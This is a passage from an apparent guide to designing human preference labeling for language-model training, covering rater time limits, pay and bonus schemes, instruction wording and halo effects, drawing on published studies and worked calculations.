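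Removing fast raters automatically can also be a mistake. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories, with median times from 108 to 418 seconds. One unusually quick rater was an English major and professional reader who kept a steady pace throughout. Leaving this rater out changed the overall result about as much as leaving out some of the much slower raters.

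### How to choose a limit

A better way to set the limit is to measure how long real checks take. In a pilot, the organizer can give raters comparisons with known answers and ask them to check every claim that could change the verdict, with no deadline. The organizer should count only the times of raters who reach the right answer for a sound reason. The average time from production work is a poor substitute because it includes raters who never checked the claims.

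The limit should then allow for slow checks as well as typical ones. Suppose half of the full checks in a pilot take less than 6 minutes, and nine in ten take less than 14. A 6-minute limit would cut off half of them. A 14-minute limit would cut off only the slowest tenth, which the organizer could handle with an extension. (The choice of a tenth is a rule of thumb, and a medical project might prefer a twentieth.)

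Setting a time limit based on the typical rater is especially risky because raters work at different speeds. In the story comparisons, the overall median was 5.2 minutes, but the slowest person's median was almost 7. A limit of 5.2 minutes would have interrupted that person on more than half of the pairs. It would also cut off hard comparisons more often than easy ones, and raters who haven't finished checking are most likely to need a shortcut on the hard ones.

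The time limit should vary by task, since looking up a single fact is much quicker than checking a summary against a long report. If raters also have to mark each error, the time measured in the pilot should include that work.

Grouping tasks that use the same text can reduce the time needed for each thorough check. The untimed readers in Pang and colleagues' study took about 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage and answer 20 questions about it, along with some further questions about each. They averaged about three minutes per question, the same as the limit in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Reading the whole passage was practical because one reading served all 20 questions. An organizer with several summaries of the same report could likewise give them all to one rater, although that rater's misunderstandings would then affect every label in the group.

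Pilot times also go out of date. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), average completion times fell for all three types of task as annotators gained experience. Audits showed that their work on summaries improved over the same period, so they seem to have become more skilled. On another project, falling times might mean that annotators had stopped checking. The organizer should measure accuracy again on items with known answers before shortening the time limit.

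### Letting raters say they cannot verify

Some checks will take longer than any limit allows, and if the interface requires a winner, labelers who haven't finished checking will have to guess. Pang and colleagues told their timed readers to make an educated guess if they were unsure, and warned that they would lose access to the work if they left too many answers blank. This made sense for a study of how hard the questions were, but in a preference dataset nobody could tell these guesses from checked answers.

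Wen and colleagues let raters say they were unsure but set the pay to discourage it. A programming rater who claimed certainty earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who chose "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea whether the program worked could therefore earn $5 on average by claiming certainty. The researchers caution against treating the stated confidence as true probabilities.

A "cannot verify" option can change which answer wins. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a polished one that contains an error, and 30% find the error while the other 70% run out of time. If three-quarters of that 70% choose the polished answer, the correct answer gets only 47.5% of the labels and loses. If everyone who runs out of time chooses "cannot verify" instead, all the remaining labels favor the correct answer.

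The option works only if choosing it doesn't reduce raters' pay or their access to future work. Some people will also use it to avoid effort, so the organizer should check how often they choose it on comparisons that pilot raters finished comfortably. It would be better to send the unverified comparisons to someone with more time or knowledge than to drop them, because dropping them would leave a dataset of mostly easy comparisons.

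### Why a minimum delay is not enough

An organizer may also want to stop raters from answering too fast. Loth and colleagues suggest short mandatory waits to make readers more deliberate, but they didn't test any. In labeling, a minimum delay prevents instant clicks, but raters can look at another tab while they wait.

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, made judges wait ten seconds before choosing which of two opinion pieces a human had written. Each piece appeared as a 150-word preview that judges could expand. In 76.3% of the 1,999 responses, they expanded neither piece. The fastest quarter of responses came in under 10.6 seconds, almost as soon as the choice became available. To read both previews in that time, a judge would have to read about 1,700 words a minute.

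The study can't show whether the delay made judgments more accurate, because both writers had access to the same AI chatbot and there was no group without a delay. But it shows that many people will wait for the button and then click it. The 20-second wait in Wu and Aji's study likewise didn't stop crowdworkers from favoring long, badly wrong answers over short correct ones.

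## Paying by the item, by the hour or by accuracy

A longer time limit won't help much if using it lowers raters' hourly pay. Xu and colleagues paid their subject experts $3.25 per question, and the experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each. They therefore earned $13 an hour if a question took 15 minutes but only $6.50 if it took 30, with no extra pay for time spent checking a doubtful claim.

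A fixed payment for each item is a piece rate. Under a piece rate,

hourly earnings = 60 × payment per item / minutes per item.

Under a piece rate, checking takes time but adds nothing to the payment, so labelers who check more earn less per hour. They lose the most on comparisons with hidden errors, because those take longest to check. In Xing's model, the lost earnings make information more costly to acquire, which lowers β.

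Raising the rate doesn't remove the tax. At $6.50 a question, the expert would earn $26 an hour by taking 15 minutes and $13 by taking 30, so hourly earnings still halve. The extra 15 minutes would now cost $6.50 in lost work instead of $3.25. (This assumes there are more questions to move on to. A rater with nothing left to label gives up only free time.)

Xu and colleagues required their experts to justify each choice in a paragraph, and set the payment to reflect how demanding the work was. Nothing suggests that the experts rushed. But if the task had required only a click for the same payment, an expert who skimmed both answers in five minutes would have earned $39 an hour.

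### Hourly pay and quotas

Hourly pay removes the financial penalty for checking answers, since a rater on $13 an hour earns the same however long each question takes. But it doesn't reward checking, so the rater can still skim both answers and spend the remaining time on something else.

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared ways of paying Mechanical Turk workers to search graphs of stars' brightness for dips that might indicate a passing planet. The researchers paid some workers for each graph, some for their time, and others for each dip they marked. None of the payments depended on accuracy, which the researchers measured using graphs that contained simulated dips. The schemes cost about the same overall but led to significant differences in accuracy and time spent.

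The researchers also blocked a different shortcut for each scheme. They made everyone spend at least five seconds on a graph, so that people paid by the graph couldn't click straight through. They allowed at most eight marks per graph, because people paid by the mark could otherwise mark dips that weren't there. They ended the session after three minutes of inactivity, to stop people paid for their time from doing nothing.

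Piece rates can work well when bad work is noticed. Mao and colleagues describe an earlier study of Safelite, a car windshield installer, in which productivity rose by 44% after the company switched from hourly wages to piece rates. Safelite also had a policy that discouraged careless work. Unlike a badly fitted windshield, which will probably leak eventually, a wrong preference label may never be noticed.

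A quota can bring back the penalty for slow work that hourly pay removes. If a company pays $13 an hour but expects four comparisons an hour, a rater who spends 30 minutes on each one will finish only two and may lose the work.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes time limits with a similar effect at Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The reporters interviewed more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. Workers who needed more than the allotted time for a task could abandon it or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, they were paid nothing if they hadn't finished when the overtime ran out. One worker faced losing the pay for two hours' work on a document because they couldn't find the second of two problems the system had flagged. Under these rules, a rater has a strong reason to submit something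 before the deadline, even if they haven't checked it. The article has no data on how the rules affected the quality of the work, and Outlier did not answer the reporters' specific questions.

The effect of pay is hard to isolate by comparing whole projects, as two early OpenAI studies illustrate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization models that mostly copied sentences from the source. Labelers liked the summaries, but the researchers suspected that the labelers were relying on simple heuristics. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers detailed training, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. Their labelers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. So many things changed between the two projects that the improvement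 is weak evidence about the effect of pay.

### Experiments with higher pay and bonuses

In 2009, Mason and Watts ran one of the first experiments on pay for online tasks. Higher pay per task led people to do more tasks, but not to do them better. People who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money didn't motivate them to do it better.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found that pay can improve quality on some tasks. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 typos. Everyone earned a base payment of $0.50. Some workers got an extra $1 however well they did, and others got it only if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Each of these groups found about 1.3 more typos than workers who were offered no bonus. Because not everyone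 earned the accuracy bonus, total pay in that group averaged $0.97 per worker, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar.

Ho and colleagues suggest that the unconditional dollar improved the work because workers feared a rejection, which would make them lose their pay and damage their rating on the platform, and higher pay gave them more to lose. When the researchers guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos. If this explanation is right, Mason and Watts got a different result because their workers knew more clearly what they had to do to get paid.

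The size of the bonus and the standard for earning it both mattered. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect. Requiring workers to find 25% of the typos others had found worked about as well as requiring 75%, but requiring 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

Accuracy bonuses also helped people spot differences between pairs of images. They had little effect when people transcribed handwriting, where accuracy was already about 95%. They didn't help with recordings of heavily accented speech either, even though workers got only 75% of the words right. People who spent longer did better in the two tasks where bonuses helped, but not in the two transcription tasks.

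Ho and colleagues therefore recommend running a pilot with fixed pay and plotting time against accuracy before offering a bonus. Such a plot can mislead because careful people may simply be slower, as the earlier examples of response times show. But the underlying idea, that a bonus helps when extra effort improves accuracy, makes sense for labeling. A bonus could persuade a rater to look up the boiling point of water on Everest, but it won't help a rater who has no medical training and sees no reason to doubt a claim about blood thinners.

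### Bonuses for checking AI output

*Bias in the Loop* tested a bonus on work closer to preference labeling. Its 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each earned £1.95, and half could win another £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy or to how many of the AI's errors people missed.

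The incentive was weak, since a typical participant's one-in-ten chance of £0.75 was worth 7.5 pence, or less than 4% of base pay. Some errors were also hard to find regardless of pay. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

The same experiment shows that extra work can discourage people from reporting errors. The researchers asked some participants to type in the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. Those participants let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A preference project may discourage error reports in the same way if raters have to write an explanation only when they report an error.

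Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, offered a much larger bonus. Raters from Prolific researched online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. They earned an hourly rate and were instructed to put quality ahead of quantity. In the bonus group, anyone who completed at least six ratings with 80% accuracy earned an extra payment equal to their hourly rate.

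The researchers measured the effect on 280 difficult sentences, about which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. The bonus slowed raters down, but accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. These raters never saw the AI's verdicts, so its mistakes indicate only that a sentence was hard. The larger gain is consistent with the bonus making people check hard cases more thoroughly, but it barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049) and came from one of several comparisons.

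Jain and colleagues also offered the bonus to raters who had help from the AI fact-checker. The bonus didn't raise their accuracy or stop them from over-relying on the AI's verdicts, although an earlier study had found that higher stakes reduced over-reliance.

So a bonus can make raters spend more time without making them much more accurate. These raters already earned an hourly wage, so checking took little away from their earnings, and a bonus might have a larger effect on people paid by the item. The 80% standard may also have seemed too hard to meet, as the 100% standard did in the typo experiment. Wen and colleagues' raters also earned more for correct judgments, but nobody did their tasks without that incentive, so its effect is unknown.

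Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, gave 90 people nine pairs of AI answers each to compare and offered a bonus worth half the base pay for passing the two gold questions among the nine. Everyone had the same offer, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

No published study appears to have varied piece rates and measured how much raters relied on length, polish or other surface cues. The two-by-two test described earlier could do this, with one group of raters earning $3.25 per comparison and the other $13 an hour. The test would need enough questions to keep the fastest raters busy, or the piece rate wouldn't penalize checking.

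### Paying for effort that nobody sees

Liu and colleagues, whose coin-flip model appeared earlier, also analyzed how to write a contract when a company can't see how carefully raters work. In their model, the company first announces how it will pay. The rater then decides what share c of the labels to do carefully, and a larger share takes more effort. The company then inspects n of the labels and pays according to the result.

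An inspected label passes with probability

(1 + kc) / 2,

where k is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how informative the inspection is. If k is 0.8, a rater who flips a coin every time passes 50% of inspections, and one who is always careful passes 90%.

The same reasoning shows how large a bonus has to be. Suppose that checking adds 10 minutes to each comparison, and that the rater could earn $15 an hour elsewhere, so each check costs $2.50. One comparison in five is a gold question, meaning that the organizer already knows the right answer, but the rater can't tell which. To be sure of checking one gold question, the rater has to check five comparisons, at a cost of $12.50. If checking raises the chance of passing a gold question from 60% to 90%, a bonus of B dollars for each pass repays the effort when

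0.30 × B ≥ 12.50, or B ≥ 41.67.

The bonus therefore has to reach about $42. Careful raters would earn it on nine gold questions in ten, which adds an average of $7.50 to the cost of every comparison. Of that, $2.50 pays for checking. Raters would collect the other $5 even if they skimmed, because skimmers pass 60% of gold questions. The organizer could recover that $5 by cutting the base pay, but only if the base pay is at least $5 per comparison.

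The table shows how the result changes with other invented figures. Careful raters pass 90% of gold questions in every row.

| Share of gold questions | Pass rate when skimming | Bonus needed per pass | Average bonus cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60% | $166.67 | $7.50 |
| 1 in 5 | 60% | $41.67 | $7.50 |
| 1 in 2 | 60% | $16.67 | $7.50 |
| 1 in 5 | 75% | $83.33 | $15.00 |
| 1 in 5 | 40% | $25.00 | $4.50 |

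Adding more gold questions makes each bonus smaller but leaves the average cost the same. It also uses paid time on comparisons whose answers the organizer already knows. Making the gold questions harder to pass by skimming reduces both the bonus and the cost. Hourly pay would reduce them too, because raters would already be earning money for the extra ten minutes. The bonus would then only have to make up for checking being more tiring than skimming.

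The calculation assumes that each rater gets a fixed number of comparisons, as Liu and colleagues' model does. If raters can take as many as they like, a bonus for every gold question passed becomes another piece rate. If skimming takes 5 minutes and a full check takes 15, a skimmer completes 12 comparisons in an hour and earns an average of $60 in bonuses at $41.67 each, while a careful rater completes four and earns $30. To avoid this, the organizer can fix the size of the batch or tie the bonus to the percentage of gold questions passed.

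### One large bonus or many small ones

An organizer could instead pay a single bonus for passing every gold question in a batch. In a batch of 20 comparisons with four gold questions, checking everything costs the rater $50. A careful rater has a 66% chance of passing all four gold questions, compared with 13% for a skimmer, so a bonus of about $95 is enough to make checking worthwhile. The single bonus costs the organizer an average of $62 per batch, compared with $150 for separate bonuses, because a skimmer would rarely win it.

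But a third of careful raters would get no bonus after doing $50 worth of checking. Most people dislike that kind of gamble and would want more than $95 to accept it. A rater who realizes partway through that they have failed a gold question also has no reason to keep checking.

Liu and colleagues analyze this trade-off for raters who dislike risk. A binary contract pays a bonus if the rater passes an overall test, and a linear contract pays in proportion to the average inspection result. They compare both with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful the rater is. As the number of inspected labels n grows, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to

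- 1 / √(I × n × log n) for the best binary contract
- 1 / (I × n) for the best linear contract.

The Fisher information, I, measures how much each inspected label reveals about the rater's care. In this model it equals k² / (1 − k²c²). Going from 25 inspected labels to 100 divides the linear contract's shortfall by 4 and the binary contract's by about 2.4. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other type of contract improves on the linear contract's rate.

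Binary contracts do worse because raters aim only a little above the cutoff. Once they are fairly likely to pass, extra care takes effort but hardly improves their chances. Some of them therefore miss the bonus through bad luck, and inspecting more labels reduces that risk only slowly. Raters who don't mind risk care only about the average payment, so a suitable linear contract reaches the ideal with any number of inspections.

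These formulas describe what happens as n becomes large, so they don't show which contract is better with four gold questions. The ideal linear contract may also require a negative base payment, but no real project could charge annotators a fee.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A bonus encourages raters to give the answer the grader accepts, which may not be the correct one. If raters can recognize the gold questions, they can check those and skim the rest. In the worked example, a bonus of $8.33 would be enough to make them check the gold questions, but even $42 would give them no reason to check the other four-fifths of the questions.

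Paying raters to agree with one another needs no answer key, but it is riskier because the majority can be wrong. Mao and colleagues cite a comparison of 14 incentive schemes in which work improved under two that tied pay to other workers' responses. The bonus in Ho and colleagues' typo experiment also depended on what other workers had found, which was reasonable for proofreading because something that several people flag as a typo almost certainly is one. But suppose that raters are choosing between a correct answer and a polished wrong one, and only 40% of the others pick the correct answer. A rater who finds the error and votes for the correct answer will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 40% of the time, while one who votes for the polished answer will agree 60% of the time and earn more on average.

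An expert grader can create a similar problem. If the expert tends to prefer detailed answers, raters who see which of their labels earned a bonus may learn to choose the longer answer.

Even a correct answer key can reward polish if the polished answer is usually the right one. If the polished answer is right on 80% of the gold questions, a rater who always chooses it earns 80% of the bonuses, and a careful rater who passes 90% gains only 10 percentage points by checking. At the costs in the worked example, the bonus would have to rise from $42 to $125 to make checking worthwhile.

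## Wording the instructions

A bonus for correct labels helps only if raters know how much correctness matters and what to do when the correct answer is worse in some other way. Raters learn this mainly from written instructions, which have differed widely between organizers.

### Guidelines from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia

*Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) reports that Google's 2023 guidelines required contract raters to make sure that answers didn't contain "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". But for judging helpfulness, the guidelines included the line quoted earlier, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check".

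One example answer in the guidelines, to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?", dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google told raters that the error was minor for that question. This seems reasonable, but raters have to find an error before they can judge whether it is minor. A wrong number would matter far more in the guidelines' lisinopril example.

Google told Alba that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been working on tone and presentation instead. If so, Google wanted those raters to prefer the better-presented answer. Their labels would mislead only if someone treated them as evidence of accuracy.

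Wu and Aji didn't rank level of detail against their other criteria, which were helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A rater could therefore choose a longer, less accurate answer for its detail and still follow the instructions. In a later version they dropped "level of detail", but they still asked raters to consider the depth of the response as part of helpfulness.

OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, were more specific. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes excerpts. The instructions described a helpful answer as one that followed the user's intention and helped with the task, and listed not giving "overly long or rambling answers" as one example of helpfulness. They described a truthful answer as one that was accurate and didn't mislead the user.

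OpenAI also told labelers what to do when these qualities conflicted. In most cases, the more truthful and harmless answer should win. A more helpful answer could beat it only if three conditions held:

- it was much more helpful
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task wasn't in a high-stakes area, such as medical or legal advice.

Under this rule, "About 70 °C" beats the long explanation that gives 85 °C for the summit of Everest, because getting the only requested number wrong is more than a slight loss of truthfulness.

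However, OpenAI used this rule only for its final evaluations. For the training data, it told labelers to put helpfulness first. One labeler might have chosen the long answer for its explanation, while another might have decided that a wrong number helps nobody, and both would have been following the instructions. All 19 labelers who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but people can find an instruction clear and still interpret it differently.

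Nvidia's guidelines for *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset of rated answers, defined helpfulness as "how useful and helpful the overall response is", which is circular. Their definition of correctness required an answer to have no mistakes and also to cover everything the prompt asked for. A short answer that omits one item and a complete answer that contains a false claim both fall short of this definition, so a low score doesn't reveal which problem the rater found. The definition of verbosity likewise combined long-winded answers with detailed ones, although a reader may welcome the detail. (Nvidia also gave raters a fuller description of each score.)

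In the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.943. Raters may have reasonably decided that a wrong answer is unhelpful, or they may have formed one general impression and used it for both scores.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited over 6,400 annotators for a third dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They encouraged annotators to check claims online, banned the use of language models, and required a short justification for each choice. These instructions are good for getting people to check facts, but for programming tasks, annotators also had to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Annotators can judge both without running the code, so instructions that include such criteria should also state that working code comes first.

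Annotators may also learn habits that aren't in the written guidelines. Those managed by Scale AI tended to call one answer clearly "better", while those managed by another vendor, Translated, gave more hedged judgments. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. But Translated's annotators worked on prompts in other languages. Those prompts may have been easier, so the models' answers may have differed less in quality.

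### Experiments on wording

Hosking and colleagues report the most relevant experiment on AI answers in an appendix. The annotators who marked errors also gave each answer an overall score. For almost every kind of error, their scores correlated more closely with the errors than did the scores from the group who used their own criteria. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect of checking for errors first.

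The two groups differed in more than the checklist. The error markers earned twice as much per pair and were told to look facts up. They also supplied the error marks used to calculate both sets of correlations. A rater who wrongly thinks an answer contains an error will probably mark the error and lower the overall score too. This would strengthen the correlation even if the checklist had no effect on the score. The result is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

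The average scores changed little. Raters without the checklist gave Falcon 40B 3.79 out of 5 and MPT 30B 3.76. Raters who marked errors on the checklist gave Falcon 3.66 and MPT 3.77, which reversed the order of the top two. They marked 8.1% of Falcon's answers as inconsistent with the request, compared with 3.1% of MPT's. The checklist could plausibly have caused the reversal, but the differences between the models are small enough that it could also be due to chance.

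Raters don't always follow a clear definition. The raters who marked errors had instructions to judge facts regardless of what the request said, and to judge each kind of error separately where possible. But when the researchers showed them an answer that belonged to a different prompt, which made it irrelevant without changing whether its facts were true, they marked more factual errors in it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, better isolated the effect of a question's wording, but their participants judged paths in a simple driving game, not answers from a language model. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. One clip might show the vehicle making three moves away from the goal and picking up a coin, for −2 points, while another shows three moves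 straight toward the goal, for −3. The first path scores higher so far, but the second reflects better decisions.

Everyone learned the scoring before judging any paths. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three questions, with nine people per question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

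Asking labelers about immediate outcomes made their choices depend more on the points collected in the clip, a small but statistically significant effect (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making also moved choices in the intended direction, but that change could easily be due to chance.

Another wording had an unintended effect. In a version of the game with random teleportation and ten people per question, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. Answers did not shift significantly toward that criterion, but they did shift significantly toward the quality of the decisions. An organizer therefore has to test the effect of a new wording.

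Training had a clearer effect. The researchers taught people to calculate either the points collected or the quality of the decisions, and gave them practice with feedback. With ten people in each group, both kinds of training moved choices strongly toward the intended criterion (p < 0.01). The trained groups also saw a reworded question, so the effect may not come from training alone. In a repeat of the experiment, people judged paths in a different game after training. Those trained on points still applied what they had learned, but those trained on decision quality, the harder calculation, did no better than an untrained group, perhaps because they were tired. This suggests giving labelers both clear wording and a short period of practice.

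*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets used to test language understanding and found that crowdworkers often copied patterns from the examples in their instructions. These workers were writing test items rather than comparing AI answers. Raters could plausibly learn patterns from examples in the same way, but the study doesn't test this.

### What raters know about the model

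Information about where an answer comes from can also change ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks. The researchers correctly told a third of them which model they were using, but told another third that it was a stronger model and the rest that it was a weaker one.

Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, and the model's description made no detectable difference.

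This experiment concerns language models, but people rated a chatbot they had used rather than choosing between two answers. It is still a good reason to hide model names from raters, as Wu and Aji did, and to avoid mentioning that one answer comes from a newer system. Telling raters what their labels are for may also affect their judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their judgments when they believed an AI system would learn from them.

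### Four common failures

Raters can interpret an undefined word such as "helpful" differently without realizing it. Consistency checks won't reveal the problem, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria. In a pilot, an organizer could ask each rater to describe a case in which they would choose the less detailed answer. Raters who can't think of one probably treat detail as the goal.

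If the better answer is the longer one in every example, raters can learn either "choose the correct answer" or "choose the longer answer." This can happen by chance. If the better answer is longer in 70% of a project's comparisons, four examples picked at random will all favor the longer answer 24% of the time. The organizer should include an example in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one.

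When two qualities conflict and the instructions don't rank them, even raters who check everything can choose the wrong answer. Suppose every rater finds the error in the long Everest answer, but 60% decide that the explanation makes up for it. The wrong answer then gets 60% of the labels. More time, higher pay or greater expertise won't fix this, because the raters already know which answer is correct. When Wu and Aji used GPT-4 as a judge with their unranked criteria, it sometimes detected the errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one.

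Many labeling tasks also have no option for "I cannot tell". A rater may think two answers are equally good, think both are bad, or find them too difficult to check. OpenAI's labelers had to mark a tie if two similarly helpful answers were untruthful or harmful in different ways and it was unclear which would do more harm. A tie could therefore mean either equal quality or uncertainty, and OpenAI dropped ties when training its reward model.

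Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* couldn't choose a tie, so someone who couldn't check a claim had to favor one answer at least slightly or reject both as invalid. A single "neither response is valid" label removed the comparison from the dataset. In survey research that Ghafouri and colleagues review, adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. This suggests that many people will give an opinion they don't hold if a form requires one.

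### Rewriting a poor instruction

This invented instruction has all four failures: "Choose the more helpful answer. Consider accuracy, relevance and level of detail. For example, a full explanation is better than a one-line reply. You do not need to check facts rigorously. If the answers have different strengths, use your best judgment. You must choose A or B."

The table rewrites it clause by clause.

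| Original clause | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Choose the more helpful answer. | Choose the answer that better gives the person what they asked for. An answer that gets the main point wrong is not helpful, however well written it is. |
| Consider accuracy, relevance and level of detail. | First compare whether the answers are correct. If they are equally correct, compare whether they cover everything the person asked for. If they are still equal, choose the one you would rather receive. |
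| For example, a full explanation is better than a one-line reply. | Study these three examples: a short correct answer beats a long wrong one, a long correct answer beats a short wrong one, and a correct answer beats a wrong one of the same length. |
| You do not need to check facts rigorously. | Look up every number, name, date or piece of advice that could change your choice. Don't use one answer as evidence against the other, and don't ask a chatbot. |
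| If the answers have different strengths, use your best judgment. | A small mistake about something the person didn't ask for can be outweighed if the answer is otherwise much more useful. Never apply this exception to health, law, money or safety. |
| You must choose A or B. | Choose A, B, "equally good", "both unacceptable" or "I could not check this". The last option does not affect your pay. |

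With the new instruction, "About 70 °C" wins the Everest comparison. A full biography of Michael Jackson that gives the wrong year for *Moonwalker* can still beat a reply that only calls him a singer, as long as the person didn't ask about the film. The exception doesn't cover an answer with a wrong drug dose.

The exception, adapted from OpenAI's rule, still requires raters to judge what counts as a small mistake. The organizer should add examples of borderline cases as raters encounter them. OpenAI likewise changed its instructions during the project when they were confusing or inconsistent.

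Better wording won't help if raters don't have time to follow it, and longer instructions take longer to read and remember. Showing the order of priorities next to the buttons and leaving the examples to a practice session would probably help.

No one has tested this rewrite. To test it, an organizer could randomly assign raters to the old or new version and run the two-by-two test on both groups.

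### Whose preferences the labels record

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, and a good argument supports that choice. If an organizer tells raters that concise answers are better, the labels will reflect the organizer's taste, and a model trained on them may suit the organizer better than its users. Ghafouri and colleagues regard alignment as partly a political question about whose judgments count as human values, and whoever writes the instructions has a lot of influence over the answer.

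This objection is weak for factual questions. Telling raters to look up a boiling point doesn't override anyone's values, and most people who ask for a number want the right one.

A vague question isn't neutral, either. In the driving game, people who were asked only which path they preferred already tended to favor good decisions over points collected. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they reworded the questions to change how people used their values to choose a path, not the values themselves, since everyone had learned the same scoring. Similarly, a rater may want answers to be true but not think to check them until told to.

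The objection is more convincing when raters have to trade one quality against another. They must make a value judgment about how small a mistake has to be before a clearer explanation outweighs it, and the rewritten instruction partly settles that question for them. OpenAI put helpfulness first in one stage of its project and truthfulness and harmlessness first in another, so the right order isn't obvious even to the people who write the rules.

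An organizer can limit the instructions' influence by setting rules only for correctness and completeness, and letting raters judge tone, length and style when both answers meet those standards. Publishing the instructions with the labels would also let others see which preferences the organizer had asked for.

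## Asking for one overall choice or for separate ratings

Even when the instructions put correctness first, a single choice doesn't show whether a rater who picked the long Everest answer overlooked the error in the number or noticed it and chose the answer anyway.

In a holistic judgment, the rater makes one choice or gives one score for a whole answer, and decides how much accuracy, completeness and clarity count. Decomposed annotation asks for a separate rating of each quality. Separate ratings should make raters think about accuracy even when something else has caught their attention, and they let the project's designer decide how much each quality counts. Some projects also have raters mark individual sentences or steps.

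Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the "overall preference" with separate ratings of qualities such as factuality, completeness and ease of understanding, because their subject experts weighed such qualities differently.

### Wu and Aji's three ratings

Wu and Aji tested this idea on the answers to their 40 general questions. After collecting overall choices, they had crowdworkers, graduates and GPT-4 compare the answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated an Elo rating for each quality. The table shows how often, based on these ratings, a long answer with about three minor factual errors would be expected to beat a short correct one.

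| Judges | Long wrong answer wins, overall choice | Long wrong answer wins, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59% | 60% |
| Graduates | 49% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 28% |

Asking about accuracy separately reversed GPT-4's verdict but barely changed people's. Even when crowdworkers judged only accuracy, they favored the long answer with errors. They also rated short correct answers (963) and short answers with several major errors (955) almost equally accurate. The graduates' ratings are based on few comparisons, so a small improvement could have gone undetected.

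GPT-4 also had a slightly different task. In the published results, it judged each quality in a separate query, whereas people judged all three in one interface, which may have made it easier for their opinions of one quality to affect the others. But GPT-4 could also judge many of these claims from what it had learned in training, while a crowdworker would have had to look them up.

### The halo effect

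A rater who has already decided that an answer is good may repeat that opinion in each separate rating. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Thorndike in 1920 and quotes a later definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes".

This probably explains why raters in Hosking and colleagues' study marked more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different prompt. They also marked those answers down for self-contradiction, but not for repetition, refusal or bad formatting.

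The general impression seems to have most influenced ratings of qualities that take effort to check, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a first impression and then assumed that a bad answer would contain errors. They suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters as partial remedies.

Language models may have a similar problem. Some of the answers in Wu and Aji's study imitated an intermediate English learner, with grammatical mistakes but no factual errors. GPT-4 gave the long version of these an accuracy rating of 1018, compared with 1200 for the fluent correct answer and 993 for the one with several minor factual errors. Bad grammar therefore cost almost as much *accuracy* as three wrong facts. (The learner-style answers may also have been vaguer, which would be a fair reason to mark them down.)

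A high correlation between ratings, such as the one between helpfulness and correctness in *HelpSteer2*, doesn't prove a halo effect. The organizer can test for one by changing a single quality, such as grammar, and checking whether the accuracy ratings change too. Giving each quality to a different group of raters would stop one rating from influencing the next, although raters would still form an impression of the whole answer.

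### Why accuracy is no easier to check

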